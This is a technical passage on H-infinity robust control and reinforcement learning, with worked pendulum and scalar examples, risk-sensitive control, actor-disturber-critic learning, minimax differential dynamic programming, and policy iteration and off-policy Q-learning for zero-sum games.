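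According to *A Novel Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Continuous-Time H∞ Control Problem*, there is no way to find γ* for general nonlinear systems, so the designer has to try values of γ. When training fails, it may be hard to tell whether the algorithm is at fault or the chosen γ was unachievable.

### Linear dynamics and the game Riccati equation

With linear dynamics x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw and the running cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the value function is quadratic, V(x) = xᵀPx. Its gradient is 2Px, and the HJI equation becomes the game Riccati equation:

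AᵀP + PA + Q − P(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²DDᵀ)P = 0

u* = −R⁻¹BᵀPx and w* = γ⁻²DᵀPx

Only the term with γ⁻² distinguishes it from the LQR equation. Control reduces future cost and the disturbance adds some of it back.

A matrix can solve this equation without being the value of the game. Wu and colleagues stress that the relevant solution is the one that keeps the loop stable when both players act, and that it exists for γ above γ*. An algorithm that only drives the error in the equation to zero could converge to another solution.

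These formulas assume that the controller sees the whole state. When it has only noisy measurements, a second Riccati equation is needed for the state estimate. According to *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems*, a controller with a gain below γ exists exactly when both equations have positive definite stabilizing solutions and the spectral radius of their product (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) is less than γ². This last condition couples the control and estimation problems, so neither can be judged on its own.

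### The pendulum solved by hand

Suppose a disturbance torque w adds to the motor torque u on the frictionless pendulum with m = 1 kg and l = 1 m, so that θ″ = 9.8 θ + u + w. Morimoto and Doya's linear test used the weights Q = diag(1, 0) and R = 1, which penalise the lean angle and the motor torque but not the angular velocity. Their Riccati equation includes a discount term and a little friction. The figures below come from a separate calculation that omits both, so they may differ from the published curves.

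Write c = 1 − 1/γ², and let p₁₂ and p₂₂ be the entries in the second column of P. The game Riccati equation then gives

2(9.8)p₁₂ + 1 − c p₁₂² = 0 and 2p₁₂ − c p₂₂² = 0

The first equation has one positive root, and the second then gives p₂₂:

p₁₂ = (9.8 + √(9.8² + c))/c and p₂₂ = √(2p₁₂/c)

The controller is u = −p₁₂θ − p₂₂θ′, and the disturber is w = (p₁₂θ + p₂₂θ′)/γ². The negative square root for p₂₂ also solves the equations, but the controller would then push in the direction of motion and destabilise the pendulum.

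| γ | Controller u | Disturber w | L2 gain achieved | Heaviest pendulum balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (LQR) | −19.7 θ − 6.3 θ′ | 0 | 2.00 | 2.0 kg |
| 2 | −26.2 θ − 8.4 θ′ | 6.5 θ + 2.1 θ′ | 1.60 | 2.7 kg |
| 1.1 | −113 θ − 36 θ′ | 93 θ + 30 θ′ | 1.10 | 11.5 kg |

The last two columns are calculated from the gains. Each of the three controllers reaches its L2 gain under a steady push. The heaviest pendulum is the one whose gravity torque just equals the motor's torque.

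The LQR controller already meets γ = 2, but the game gives a different controller because it minimises the worst-case J from every starting state, which is a stronger requirement than meeting the bound. From a lean of 0.1 radians, the worst disturbance at γ = 2 makes J equal to 1.17 with the LQR controller and 0.82 with the game's controller. With no disturbance, J is 0.62 and 0.66 respectively, so the protection has only a small drawback at this γ. The drawback is larger at γ = 1.1, where a lean of 0.1 radians makes the motor apply about 11 newton-metres instead of 2.

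In this example, the disturber's policy at the saddle point is w = −u/γ², which cancels a fixed fraction of the motor's torque, a quarter of it at γ = 2. The pendulum then moves as if its mass were 1/(1 − 1/γ²), which is 1.33 kg at γ = 2 and 5.8 kg at γ = 1.1, so training against this disturber amounts to training on a heavier pendulum. The controller tolerates twice these masses, because it is also an LQR controller for the heavier pendulum (with a lower weight on effort) and keeps the LQR margin of a factor of two. This equivalence depends on the disturbance entering where the control does. If gusts moved the pendulum in some other way, the worst disturbance would not act like an error in the mass.

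The γ = 2 controller still can't hold up the 3 kg pendulum from Morimoto and Doya's swing-up test. With these weights, holding it up requires γ below about 1.73. The small-gain condition in the previous section requires γ below 1.5, which is stricter because the condition has to cover every Δ of that size.

As γ approaches 1, c approaches zero and the gains grow without limit. At γ = 1 the two equations contradict each other, since the second requires p₁₂ = 0 and the first then becomes 1 = 0. Just below 1, real solutions exist again, but each assigns a negative value to some state, so none can be the value function, and therefore γ* = 1.

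A short argument shows that a better algorithm could not get round this limit. Let p = √9.8 ≈ 3.13, the rate at which the uncontrolled pendulum falls away. Multiply the equation of motion by e^(−pt) and integrate from rest. If the controller keeps the pendulum from running away, the terms with θ cancel, leaving

∫ e^(−pt) u dt = −∫ e^(−pt) w dt

Now let the disturber apply w = e^(−pt). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, any u that keeps the pendulum up must have at least as much energy as w, and u is part of z. The pendulum also leans a little, because a state-feedback controller doesn't react until the state has moved. The energy of z therefore exceeds the energy of w for any such controller, linear or not. This limit comes from the pendulum's instability and the weight on effort. With a weight R on u², the same argument gives a lower bound of √R on the gain from w to z.

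### The disturber as an attitude to risk

The same Riccati equation also arises in a problem that has no opponent. Let ordinary Gaussian noise drive the system, and let C be the accumulated cost, the energy of z. LQR minimises the average of C. Risk-sensitive control minimises

2γ² log E[ exp(C/(2γ²)) ]

The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight. For large γ, the expression is approximately E[C] + Var(C)/(4γ²), so the designer accepts a higher average cost in return for lower variance. Risk aversion increases as γ decreases, and disappears when γ is infinite.

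According to *Risk-sensitive control, single controller games and linear programming* (2023), Howard and Matheson introduced the exponential criterion, and Jacobson and Whittle developed it in control theory. In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, Jacobson (1973) solved two linear problems with exponential costs and showed that their controllers are the same as those of two deterministic games, one cooperative and one noncooperative. The noncooperative game is between the controller and the disturber. In the cooperative game, the noise helps the controller, which corresponds to a designer who likes risk.

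One step of the problem shows where the opponent comes from. Let ξ be a standard Gaussian number and c(ξ) the cost it leads to. The expectation is an integral of exp(c(ξ)/(2γ²)) times the Gaussian density, which is proportional to exp(−ξ²/2). The two exponents add up to

(c(ξ) − γ²ξ²)/(2γ²)

The numerator is the disturber's payoff, which subtracts γ² times the disturbance energy. If c is quadratic and the numerator curves downwards, the integral equals the exponential's peak value times a constant. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by 2γ² gives the maximum of c(ξ) − γ²ξ² over ξ, plus a constant that does not affect the choice of control. Repeating this step backwards in time turns the risk-sensitive problem into the min-max problem. If c grows as fast as γ²ξ² or faster, the integral is infinite, which corresponds to reaching the critical attenuation level in the min-max problem.

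The penalty on the disturber's energy therefore plays the same role as the low probability of large Gaussian disturbances. Designing against an opponent and designing to limit variance can lead to the same controller. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, present both problems in discrete time, with the same Riccati equation and optimal controller. Başar and Bernhard's textbook, *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, treats H-infinity control as a dynamic game throughout.

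Jacobson pointed out that the risk-sensitive gains, unlike the LQR gains, depend on the strength of the noise. For a fixed level of risk aversion, stronger noise makes the control problem more demanding, just as a disturbance with more influence on the state does in the game.

Many controllers can meet a given γ. *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers* (Glover and Doyle, 1988) showed that, among these, the risk-sensitive controller maximises a certain entropy integral. The exact equivalence with a deterministic game depends on linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, since only then does the integral over the noise reduce to the peak of its integrand. More generally, *Robust Designs Through Risk Sensitivity* relates risk-averse designs to stochastic games, which include random noise as well as an opponent.

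The equivalence lets reinforcement learning methods use either objective. The exponential is awkward for policy-gradient methods because it destroys the additive structure of the reward, so *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* instead solves the game against a hypothetical adversary. Cui and colleagues use the equivalence in the other direction, from risk sensitivity to robustness. The optimal risk-sensitive controller keeps the H-infinity norm below γ, so it tolerates model errors up to the small-gain limit.

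## Learning the controller and the disturber online

The pendulum's game in the previous section could be solved by hand because the dynamics were linear and known. For other systems, Morimoto and Doya use a critic to learn the min-max value function, and they improve the controller's and the disturber's policies while both act on the system. A journal version followed in *Neural Computation* in 2005. The fullest account is Morimoto's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

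### The augmented reward

The critic learns from an augmented reward, which adds a term for the disturbance to the ordinary reward r:

q = r(x, u) + γ²wᵀw

The controller maximises the total of q and the disturber minimises it. If r = −zᵀz, then q is the negative of the running payoff in the previous section, so the game is the same with its signs reversed.

The term added to the controller's reward grows with the disturbance because it is the disturber's energy penalty. The game is zero-sum, so a penalty for the disturber is an equal reward for the controller.

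At γ = 2 and a lean of 0.1 radians, the disturber from the previous section applies a torque of 0.65. This gives the controller a bonus of 1.7 per second, while the penalty for the lean is only 0.01. A controller that trains against a fixed disturber could therefore learn to let the pendulum fall. The learning rules below avoid this only as long as each policy the controller adopts keeps the pendulum up.

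Morimoto and Doya's method is more general because it allows any reward r and doesn't require the target to be a state of rest, but the L2-gain guarantee holds only if r is minus the square of some error output. Their swing-up reward, cos θ − 1 − 0.04u², meets this condition because it is never positive.

The value function V is the total of future q, discounted with the time constant τ, so the continuous-time temporal-difference error keeps its form with q in place of r:

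δ = q − V/τ + dV/dt

Setting δ to zero for the best u and the worst w gives the discounted HJI equation. The algorithm tries to solve this equation from experience by reducing δ while improving both policies.

### Updating the critic

Let the critic have parameters v₁, v₂ and so on. Each has an eligibility trace eᵢ, a fading record of how much that parameter has recently affected the predicted value. The update rules are

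deᵢ/dt = −eᵢ/κ + ∂V/∂vᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = η δ eᵢ

where κ sets how quickly the trace fades and η is the learning rate. The trace is needed because a surprise now also shows that the predictions of a moment ago were wrong. Morimoto derives the rule from gradient descent. The error in V at any time equals the discounted integral of all later values of δ, so reducing the squared error seems to require knowing the future. Exchanging the order of integration turns this into a sum over the past, which the trace stores. The derivation gives κ = τ, and a shorter κ relies more on the critic's own later predictions.

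On a computer, the loop runs in steps of length Δt:

1. Read the state x, compute u and w from the two policies, and apply both.
2. Measure the next state x′ and compute δ = q + [(1 − Δt/τ)V(x′) − V(x)]/Δt.
3. Update each trace to (1 − Δt/κ)eᵢ + Δt ∂V/∂vᵢ, and add η δ eᵢ Δt to each critic parameter.
4. Improve the two policies by one of the methods described below.

Apart from the factor 1/Δt, this δ is the ordinary discrete-time error with the discount factor β = 1 − Δt/τ. The designer should fix τ and calculate β from it. With β = 0.99, τ is 1 second for steps of 10 milliseconds but only 0.1 seconds for steps of 1 millisecond. That is below the 0.16 seconds at which an optimal policy for the discounted LQR problem can let the pendulum fall. In *Bridging Discrete and Continuous RL*, Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025) describe sensitivity to the time step as a major challenge in carrying discrete-time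 algorithms over to continuous time, and say that it often makes learning unstable or slow.

### Learning both policies from noise

The actor-disturber-critic method needs no model. It adds random exploration noise to both inputs:

u = A_u(x; vᵘ) + n_u and w = A_w(x; vʷ) + n_w

Here A_u and A_w are function approximators with parameters vᵘ and vʷ. Their update rules differ only in sign:

dvᵘ/dt = η_u δ n_u ∂A_u/∂vᵘ and dvʷ/dt = −η_w δ n_w ∂A_w/∂vʷ

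If the noise raised u and δ was positive, the first rule makes the controller choose a higher u in similar states. The second rule moves the disturber away from any noise that helped the controller.

One example is the frictionless 1 kg pendulum with q = −θ² − u² + 4w², so γ = 2, and no discounting. The controller starts at u = −15θ − 5θ′, which keeps the pendulum up, and the disturber starts at zero. Suppose the critic has learned the exact value of this controller and disturber pair. At θ = 0.1 and θ′ = 0, the controller applies −1.5, and δ is zero without noise.

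Let only the controller explore, with n_u = −0.1. The stronger push uses more torque but returns the pendulum faster, and δ is +0.125. The gain on θ then changes at the rate

η_u × 0.125 × (−0.1) × 0.1 = −0.00125 η_u

This moves it from −15 towards −26.2, its value at the saddle point. If only the disturber explores, with n_w = 0.1, δ is −0.395. The minus sign in the disturber's rule makes its gain on θ grow at the rate 0.00395 η_w, so it learns to push the pendulum further in the direction it is leaning. The gains on θ′ stay the same because θ′ is zero.

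When both explore at once, the effects add up to δ = −0.27. The disturber's gain still moves in the right direction, but the controller's gain now changes by +0.0027 η_u, which is the wrong direction. The controller's noise helped, but the disturber's noise did more harm, and the rule uses only the sum of the two effects. If the two noises are independent and average zero, such mistakes cancel over many steps, though they slow learning. Morimoto identified this credit-assignment problem as a possible obstacle in nonlinear systems, and trained the actor and the disturber in turns to avoid it.

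The noise must also change slowly enough to move the machine, since a pendulum hardly responds to a torque that changes sign every millisecond. For a robot learning to stand up, Morimoto passed random noise through a low-pass filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. For a sense of scale, that robot's ordinary actor-critic used τ = 0.5 seconds, κ = 0.1 seconds and learning rates of 0.02.

### Reading both policies off the critic

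The second method doesn't store separate policies. It uses the closed-form policies from the previous section, which hold when both inputs enter the dynamics linearly and effort has a quadratic cost. Only the signs change, because V is now a reward:

u = ½ R⁻¹gᵀ∇V and w = −(1/(2γ²)) kᵀ∇V

In the example, the slope of V with respect to θ′ is −4.35 at a lean of 0.1. The formulas give u = −4.35/2 = −2.17 and w = 4.35/8 = 0.54. The controller's torque goes from −1.5 to −2.17 in one step, most of the way to −2.62, its value at the saddle point. The first method would take many small updates to make the same change.

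The critic learned its values without a disturber, so they now need updating. Under the new policies δ is −0.73, which means the values are too high. The critic represents the value as V = −(p₁₁θ² + 2p₁₂θθ′ + p₂₂θ′²). Raising p₁₁ lowers V, so the trace for p₁₁ is negative, and its product with the negative δ is positive. The rule therefore raises p₁₁ from about 69 towards 82, its value at the saddle point.

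Morimoto also gives a version for other convex costs on the inputs, in which the inverse function of the cost's derivative replaces the factor ½R⁻¹. This version keeps the commanded torque within a motor's limit if the cost becomes infinitely steep at that limit.

Neither method needs f, the part of the dynamics that doesn't depend on the inputs, because both measure dV/dt as the system moves. The value-gradient method does need the input gains g and k, which determine how strongly each input accelerates the system. A designer can take them from a model or learn them from data, as Morimoto and Doya did in the swing-up task. An error in g matters because, for the pendulum, it is equivalent to using the wrong mass.

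The actor-disturber-critic needs neither gain, but the disturber must be able to apply its disturbance during training. This is easy in a simulator. On a real pendulum, the motor could supply an extra torque, but a disturber that imitates wind gusts would need separate hardware.

### Conditions for learning

In the linear task, Morimoto and Doya started with a controller designed in advance to stabilise the pendulum. A controller that lets the linear pendulum fall can have an infinite cost, which leaves the critic with no finite value to learn. Starting with a stabilising controller also keeps learning away from policies that collect the bonus by falling. However, the designer must already know enough about the system to stabilise it.

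They also replaced the critic's gradient rule with recursive least squares in this task. Because V is linear in p₁₁, p₁₂ and p₂₂, setting δ to zero at each moment gives one linear equation in these three unknowns. Recursive least squares updates the best fit to all the equations so far, so it makes better use of each measurement and has no learning rate to tune. This approach works because the true value function is known to be quadratic.

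For the swing-up, Morimoto and Doya needed a more flexible critic, so they used a normalised Gaussian network. It places bell-shaped functions around the state space and divides each by the sum of them all. The resulting basis functions add up to one, so V at any state is a weighted average of the parameters, and the functions centred nearest that state have the most weight. V is smooth, and its slope can be computed directly from the formula. However, the number of functions needed to cover the state space grows exponentially with its dimension, which is manageable for a pendulum with two state variables but not for most robots.

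The designer must also choose γ above the critical level, and the learning rules do not check this. The papers test the rules in simulation but do not prove that they converge. The next section describes later methods that have convergence proofs.

Morimoto also tried the actor-disturber-critic on the simulated stand-up robot, which has three links and two motorised joints. An upper level, trained beforehand, chose a sequence of intermediate postures, and the controller and disturber learned the movements between them. The controller could apply up to 24 newton-metres and the disturber up to 10. The table gives the number of successes in 100 attempts, first with the hip friction used in training and then with six times as much.

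| Controller | Training friction | Six times the friction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a disturber | 27 | 11 |
| Trained with a disturber | 17 | 17 |

The controller trained with a disturber did equally well at both friction levels, but it did worse than the other controller under the training conditions. Its lead of 17 to 11 at the higher friction could be chance, with 100 attempts each. The other controller's drop from 27 to 11 is harder to attribute to chance. Both controllers succeeded in less than a third of their attempts, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method works on harder problems.

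### Solving the game along one trajectory

A walking robot has too many state variables for a critic that covers the whole state space. *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (Morimoto and Atkeson, 2002) therefore solves the game only near one trajectory, and it needs a model to do so. It extends differential dynamic programming, which repeatedly improves a planned sequence of inputs, by adding a disturbance w to the plan. The controller minimises a cost that includes −wᵀGw at each step, so the matrix G plays the same role as γ². Smaller entries in G penalise the disturbance less and make the controller more cautious.

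The method repeats three steps:

1. Run the model forward with the current inputs and disturbances, and record the trajectory.
2. Work backwards from the end. At each time step, approximate the cost of that step plus the value of the next state by a quadratic function of small changes in the state, the input and the disturbance.
3. Change the input to minimise this function and the disturbance to maximise it.

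Write C for the function in step 2, with subscripts for its derivatives and Δx, Δu and Δw for the small changes. Step 3 then solves two linked equations:

Δu = −C_uu⁻¹(C_u + C_ux Δx + C_uw Δw)

Δw = −C_ww⁻¹(C_w + C_wx Δx + C_wu Δu)

The two changes depend on each other because, over a whole time step, the damage from a push depends on the torque applied with it. The maximum over Δw exists only if C_ww is negative definite. This condition fails if G is too small, so the designer can detect the problem directly, which the continuous-time rules do not allow. The solution also includes a feedback law that corrects the input in proportion to the state's deviation from the planned trajectory.

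Morimoto and Atkeson tested the method on a simulated five-link biped, 0.4 metres tall and weighing 2 kg. Its state consists of five angles and five angular velocities. The controller drives the hips and knees, while the disturber can apply torques there and at the ankle, where the controller has no motor. The cost penalises torque, deviations from a walking pattern that a hand-designed controller produced, and deviations from a speed of 0.4 metres per second. Further penalties apply when a step does not begin with the foot on the ground or does not end in a posture from which the next can start.

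They compared the minimax controller with standard differential dynamic programming, which has no disturber, and with a hand-tuned controller. On the model itself, the minimax controller's mean squared torque was 9 percent higher than the standard method's, but only about half the hand-tuned controller's. They then added friction that none of the designs had allowed for. All three controllers kept walking at the lower friction level. At three times that level, the standard controller fell after 24 steps and the hand-tuned one after 49, while the minimax controller was still walking when they stopped the trial at 1,000.

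The gap is wide, and achieving it took little extra torque. The standard method used the least torque on the model and fell first. However, the test covers only two levels of one kind of model error. Morimoto and Atkeson also set the parameters, including G, for the best results in both robustness and energy efficiency, so the result doesn't show how well a G chosen in advance would do.

They also used the robust controller to improve the model. Because the robot stayed on its feet, it could collect data on the model's prediction errors. They fitted 20 local linear models to these errors along the walking cycle, added them to the original model and designed the controller again. At the higher friction level, this cut the mean squared torque by about a third, from 0.171 to 0.113 (N·m)². The first controller had used extra energy to be robust to the unknown friction, and some of that energy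 was no longer needed once the model included the friction.

The feedback law applies only near the planned trajectory and depends on the time since the step began, so a push that delays the robot can leave it following the wrong part of the plan. Morimoto and Atkeson left a time-independent controller for future work. *Biped Walking Control Using a Trajectory Library* likewise points out that a controller built on a single trajectory has only limited stability. Morimoto, Zeglin and Atkeson (2003), in *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, used the method to optimise how a real biped swings its leg, a narrower task than walking.

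## Policy iteration and Q-learning from measured data

The learning rules in the previous section change the gains by small amounts and have no proof of convergence. For linear systems with quadratic costs, control engineers have developed methods that can reach the same saddle point in a few large steps, each of which solves a set of linear equations. The early methods derive these equations from a model, and later ones derive them from recorded states, controls and disturbances.

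### Policy iteration with a known model

Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policies and using that value to improve them. Take the linear system x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw with the policies u = −Kx and w = Lx. If the system is stable under this pair, its payoff from x is xᵀPx, where P solves

(A − BK + DL)ᵀP + P(A − BK + DL) + Q + KᵀRK − γ²LᵀL = 0

This is a Lyapunov equation, which is linear in P and so easier to solve than the quadratic game Riccati equation. The improved policies are K = R⁻¹BᵀP and L = γ⁻²DᵀP, and the next round evaluates them.

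One example is the scalar system x′ = x + u + w with Q = R = 1 and γ = 2, which grows exponentially without control. With an initial gain of K = 3 and no disturbance, the Lyapunov equation is −4P + 10 = 0, so P = 2.5. The improved gains are K = 2.5 and L = 2.5/4 = 0.625. The next equation is −1.75P + 5.6875 = 0, so P = 3.25.

| Round | K | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 3.25 |
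| 3 | 3.25 | 0.8125 | 3.103 |
| Saddle point | 3.097 | 0.774 | 3.097 |

Updating both players at once is Newton's method on the game Riccati equation. Let S = BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²DDᵀ and write the equation as F(P) = AᵀP + PA + Q − PSP = 0. Newton's method replaces P with P + E, drops the term that is quadratic in E and solves what is left:

(A − SP)ᵀE + E(A − SP) = −F(P)

The matrix A − SP describes the system under the two policies computed from P. Substituting E = P_new − P and rearranging gives the Lyapunov equation above. In the example, F(2.5) is 1.3125 and the slope of F there is −1.75, so the Newton step of 0.75 takes P from 2.5 to 3.25, as in the table. Near the solution, each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

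Kleinman's method is the same iteration without L, applied to the single-player LQR problem. *Data-Driven Policy Iteration Without an Initial Stabilizing Policy* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) restates its guarantees that, if the first gain stabilises the system, every later gain does too and the cost never rises between iterations.

Policy iteration for the game has no such guarantee from an arbitrary stabilising start. Suppose γ = 1.1 in the same example, and the iteration starts from the LQR gain, K = 2.414, with no disturbance. The first round gives P = 2.414 and a disturber with L = 1.995. Together the two policies make the state grow at the rate 1 − 2.414 + 1.995 = 0.581. The Lyapunov equation still has a solution, P = −1.73, but the game's value can't be negative. The next rounds give −0.58 and −0.48, and the iteration settles on the wrong root of the Riccati equation, which gives a controller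 that pushes the state away from the target.

### Nested loops

A nested scheme avoids this by fixing the disturber's gain L and finding the best controller against it before updating L once. It then repeats both steps. With L fixed, the controller faces an ordinary single-player problem. At γ = 1.1, solving each of these problems exactly gives successive values of P = 2.41, 5.27, 7.95, 10.03, 11.33, 11.88 and finally 12.00, which is correct to two decimals.

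Each of those numbers comes from running an inner loop. If the inner loop also uses policy iteration, it needs a starting controller that stabilises the system against the current disturber. By the end L is 9.9, so the starting controller's gain has to exceed 10.9, and the LQR gain is far too small.

*Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (Wang, 2026) handles this by assuming a better initial controller, one that already keeps the worst disturbance's payoff finite. In the example, that means a gain above about 11.4. The algorithm starts every inner loop from this controller. A designer who wants a demanding γ therefore has to find a controller that meets it before the algorithm can search for the best one.

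### Q-learning for discrete-time games

Both schemes above use A, B and D. In *Model-Free Q-Learning Designs for Linear Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Games*, Al-Tamimi, Lewis and Abu-Khalaf (2007) removed the need for them in discrete time. Their critic estimates a Q-function, which is the payoff of taking any inputs u and w now and following the two policies afterwards. With x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Dw as the next state,

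Q(x, u, w) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²wᵀw + (x⁺)ᵀPx⁺

Since x⁺ is linear in x, u and w, this is a quadratic form with a single matrix H. Setting its derivatives with respect to the two inputs to zero gives two linear equations for the improved policies:

H_uu u + H_uw w + H_ux x = 0

H_wu u + H_ww w + H_wx x = 0

The subscripts mark the blocks of H. For example, H_uu is R + BᵀPB and H_uw is BᵀPD. The algorithm never needs B, D or P separately, because it learns the blocks directly:

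1. Apply the current policies with exploration noise on both inputs, and record x, u, w and x⁺.
2. For each recorded step, add the payoff of that step to the current estimate of the value at x⁺.
3. Fit H to these sums by least squares.
4. Solve the two equations for the new policies, and compute the new value of each state from H.

For a system with n states, m controls and q disturbances, H has (n+m+q)(n+m+q+1)/2 distinct entries. The pendulum has two states, one control and one disturbance, so H has ten distinct entries and the algorithm needs at least ten recorded steps to determine them.

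Without the noise, u is always −Kx and w is always Lx, so no amount of data can separate the effect of either input from that of the state. The noise doesn't bias the result, because the Q-function takes the inputs the system received, noise included.

The block H_ww = DᵀPD − γ²I must remain negative definite, which generalises Lee and colleagues' condition that P stay below γ²I. If the iteration starts from P = 0, each round adds one step to the length of the game. In that case, γ is too small if H_ww stops being negative definite, so a designer with accurate data can detect an unachievable γ without a model.

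This algorithm is a form of value iteration. It updates the value by one step per round instead of fully evaluating a policy pair, so it does not need a stabilising policy to start. Li and Dong (2025) point out in *Output-Feedback Stabilizing Policy Iteration for Convergence Assurance of Unknown Discrete-Time Systems* that value iteration usually takes many rounds and that its intermediate policies may not stabilise the system. Al-Tamimi and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to the solution of the game Riccati equation and used it to design an autopilot for a simulated F-16 aircraft.

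### Tuning everything at once in nonlinear games

*Online Solution of Nonlinear Two-Player Zero-Sum Games Using Synchronous Policy Iteration* (Vamvoudakis and Lewis, 2012) proposed a method for nonlinear systems in continuous time. Like the actor-disturber-critic, it has a critic, a controller and a disturber that all learn while the system runs. The critic represents the value function as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions. The controller and the disturber use the closed-form policies from the HJI equation, each with its own copy of the weights.

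The algorithm adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the mismatch in the HJI equation at the current state. The other two sets of weights follow the critic's, with extra terms that keep the system stable while all three are still inaccurate. Vamvoudakis and Lewis proved stability during learning and convergence to an approximate local solution. Their algorithm solves a game that is hard to solve by hand, but it assumes known dynamics, so it doesn't protect the designer from errors in the model.

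The proof also requires persistent excitation, meaning that the motion keeps providing information about every weight. Engineers add probing signals to achieve this, but for a nonlinear system it is hard to know in advance which signals will be enough.

*Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (Shangguan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies online critic learning to a nonlinear game with safety limits. A safeguarding term in their controller grows without bound near the edge of the safe region. This term can hold the system at a safe point that is not the target, so they add a sideways push to free the system and treat the push as part of the disturbance in the H-infinity problem. In their simulations, the system gets stuck less often.

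### Off-policy learning in continuous time

An on-policy method evaluates a pair of policies with data from a system that is running those policies. An off-policy method can evaluate the pair with data from any inputs. To see how, let u and w be whatever the system received, and let K and L be the gains to evaluate. The dynamics are then

x′ = (A − BK + DL)x + B(u + Kx) + D(w − Lx)

The last two terms correct for the difference between the inputs that acted and the inputs that the policies would have chosen. Now differentiate xᵀPx along the motion, where P solves the Lyapunov equation for K and L. That equation replaces the terms with A − BK + DL by known costs:

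d(xᵀPx)/dt = −xᵀ(Q + KᵀRK − γ²LᵀL)x + 2(u + Kx)ᵀBᵀPx + 2(w − Lx)ᵀDᵀPx

The unknown matrices B and D still appear, but only in the products BᵀP and DᵀP. The improvement step sets these equal to RK₊ and γ²L₊, where K₊ and L₊ are the next gains. Substituting them and integrating over an interval gives

change in xᵀPx = −∫ xᵀ(Q + KᵀRK − γ²LᵀL)x dt + 2∫ (u + Kx)ᵀRK₊x dt + 2γ² ∫ (w − Lx)ᵀL₊x dt

The unknowns in this equation are P, K₊ and L₊, and every other quantity is either recorded or chosen by the designer. The unknowns enter linearly, so each interval of data gives one equation for a least-squares fit. They contain n(n+1)/2 + (m+q)n unknown numbers, or seven for the pendulum. The solution gives both P, the value of the old pair, and K₊ and L₊, the gains of the new pair. The next round can use the same recording.

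The fit has a unique answer only if the columns of the data matrix are linearly independent (the rank condition). This requires at least as many intervals as unknowns, and both u and w must vary in ways that a linear function of x does not explain. If w is zero throughout the recording, the condition fails however long the recording is, because the data contain no information about how a disturbance would enter the system.

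The same equation shows why on-policy schemes have to set the disturbance themselves. They drop the last two integrals, which is correct only if u = −Kx and w = Lx at every moment. If the real disturbance differs from Lx, as wind does, the missing integral biases P, and the engineer cannot correct for it without knowing D. Kiumarsi, Lewis and Jiang (2017), in *H∞ Control of Linear Discrete-Time Systems*, say a main advantage of their off-policy method is that it does not have to set the disturbance. The method still requires measuring the disturbance, which can be difficult with wind.

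Luo, Wu and Huang (2015) extend the idea to nonlinear systems in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for H∞ Control Design*. They represent the value function and the policies by neural networks and fit the weights by least squares. They test the method on a linear F-16 model and a nonlinear system that couples a rotating mass to a sliding cart. With nonlinear dynamics, the networks only approximate the value function, so the fit alone doesn't guarantee the L2-gain bound.

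If the recording comes from the real machine, there is no model error, and the bound protects against outside disturbances and later changes to the machine, such as wear or a heavier load. If the recording comes from a simulator, the method learns the game defined by the simulator, and the bound still has to cover the difference between the simulator and the machine.

Li, Liang and Ma (2026), in *Model-Free Current Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motors via ESO-Based Disturbance Feedforward*, simulate changes of this sort in an electric motor. An observer estimates all unmodelled effects as a single signal, which the controller cancels. Off-policy learning then finds the H-infinity feedback for the remaining error. Without retraining, the current control stayed nearly unchanged when resistance, inductance and magnet flux all went to 20 percent or 200 percent of their nominal values.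 The observer probably accounts for much of this tolerance. The cancellation leaves a simple integrator whose input scaling the designer picks, so the learning problem is easy.

### Learning the gains without the value

A controller needs only K to run, but the regression above also estimates P, which contains most of the unknowns when the state has many dimensions. Wu and colleagues eliminate P by finding weights for the intervals such that the weighted changes in xxᵀ sum to zero. Adding the regression equations with the same weights cancels every term that contains P and leaves equations for the gains alone.

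The scalar example shows the effect. Continue from K = 2.5 and L = 0.625, and suppose two experiments of one second each keep the state at exactly 1. The change in x² is zero, so P drops out without any weighting. With u = −1 and w = 0, the equation is

3K₊ − 5L₊ = 5.6875

With u = 0 and w = −1, it is

5K₊ − 13L₊ = 5.6875

The solution is K₊ = 3.25 and L₊ = 0.8125, the same gains as in the third row of the table. The calculation did not use the values of A, B or D. These data cannot determine P, because its coefficient is zero in both equations.

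Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, one rank condition on the data determines whether the gains are unique and a different one determines whether P is unique. The condition for the gains depends only on the recorded data, so an engineer can check it once. If it is met, it holds in every round in which the current pair of gains stabilises the system.

They tested the method on a model of power-grid frequency control with three states, one control and one disturbance, at γ = 5. There are six unknown gains and six unknown entries of P. Three recordings have different properties:

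| Recording | Gains unique? | P unique? | Error in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 intervals with sinusoids on both inputs | yes | yes | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One return to the origin, then 12 loops that start and end there | yes | no | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| No probing of either input | no | not reported | none obtained |

The algorithm makes the same Newton steps as simultaneous policy iteration, so it needs the same number of rounds (four in this test), but each round is smaller. With 50 states, one control and one disturbance, the regression has 100 unknowns instead of 1,375 and uses about 0.15 MB of working memory instead of 15.5 MB. Cancelling P takes extra work once, but the method makes up for it after about three rounds.

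Cancelling P doesn't necessarily reduce the data needed. It uses up one interval for each independent change in xxᵀ, and ordinary recordings have as many of these changes as P has entries, so the 50-state test used 1,475 intervals for both methods. Recordings with closed loops, where the state returns to its starting point, need fewer intervals, but steering an unknown system back to that point is itself a control problem.

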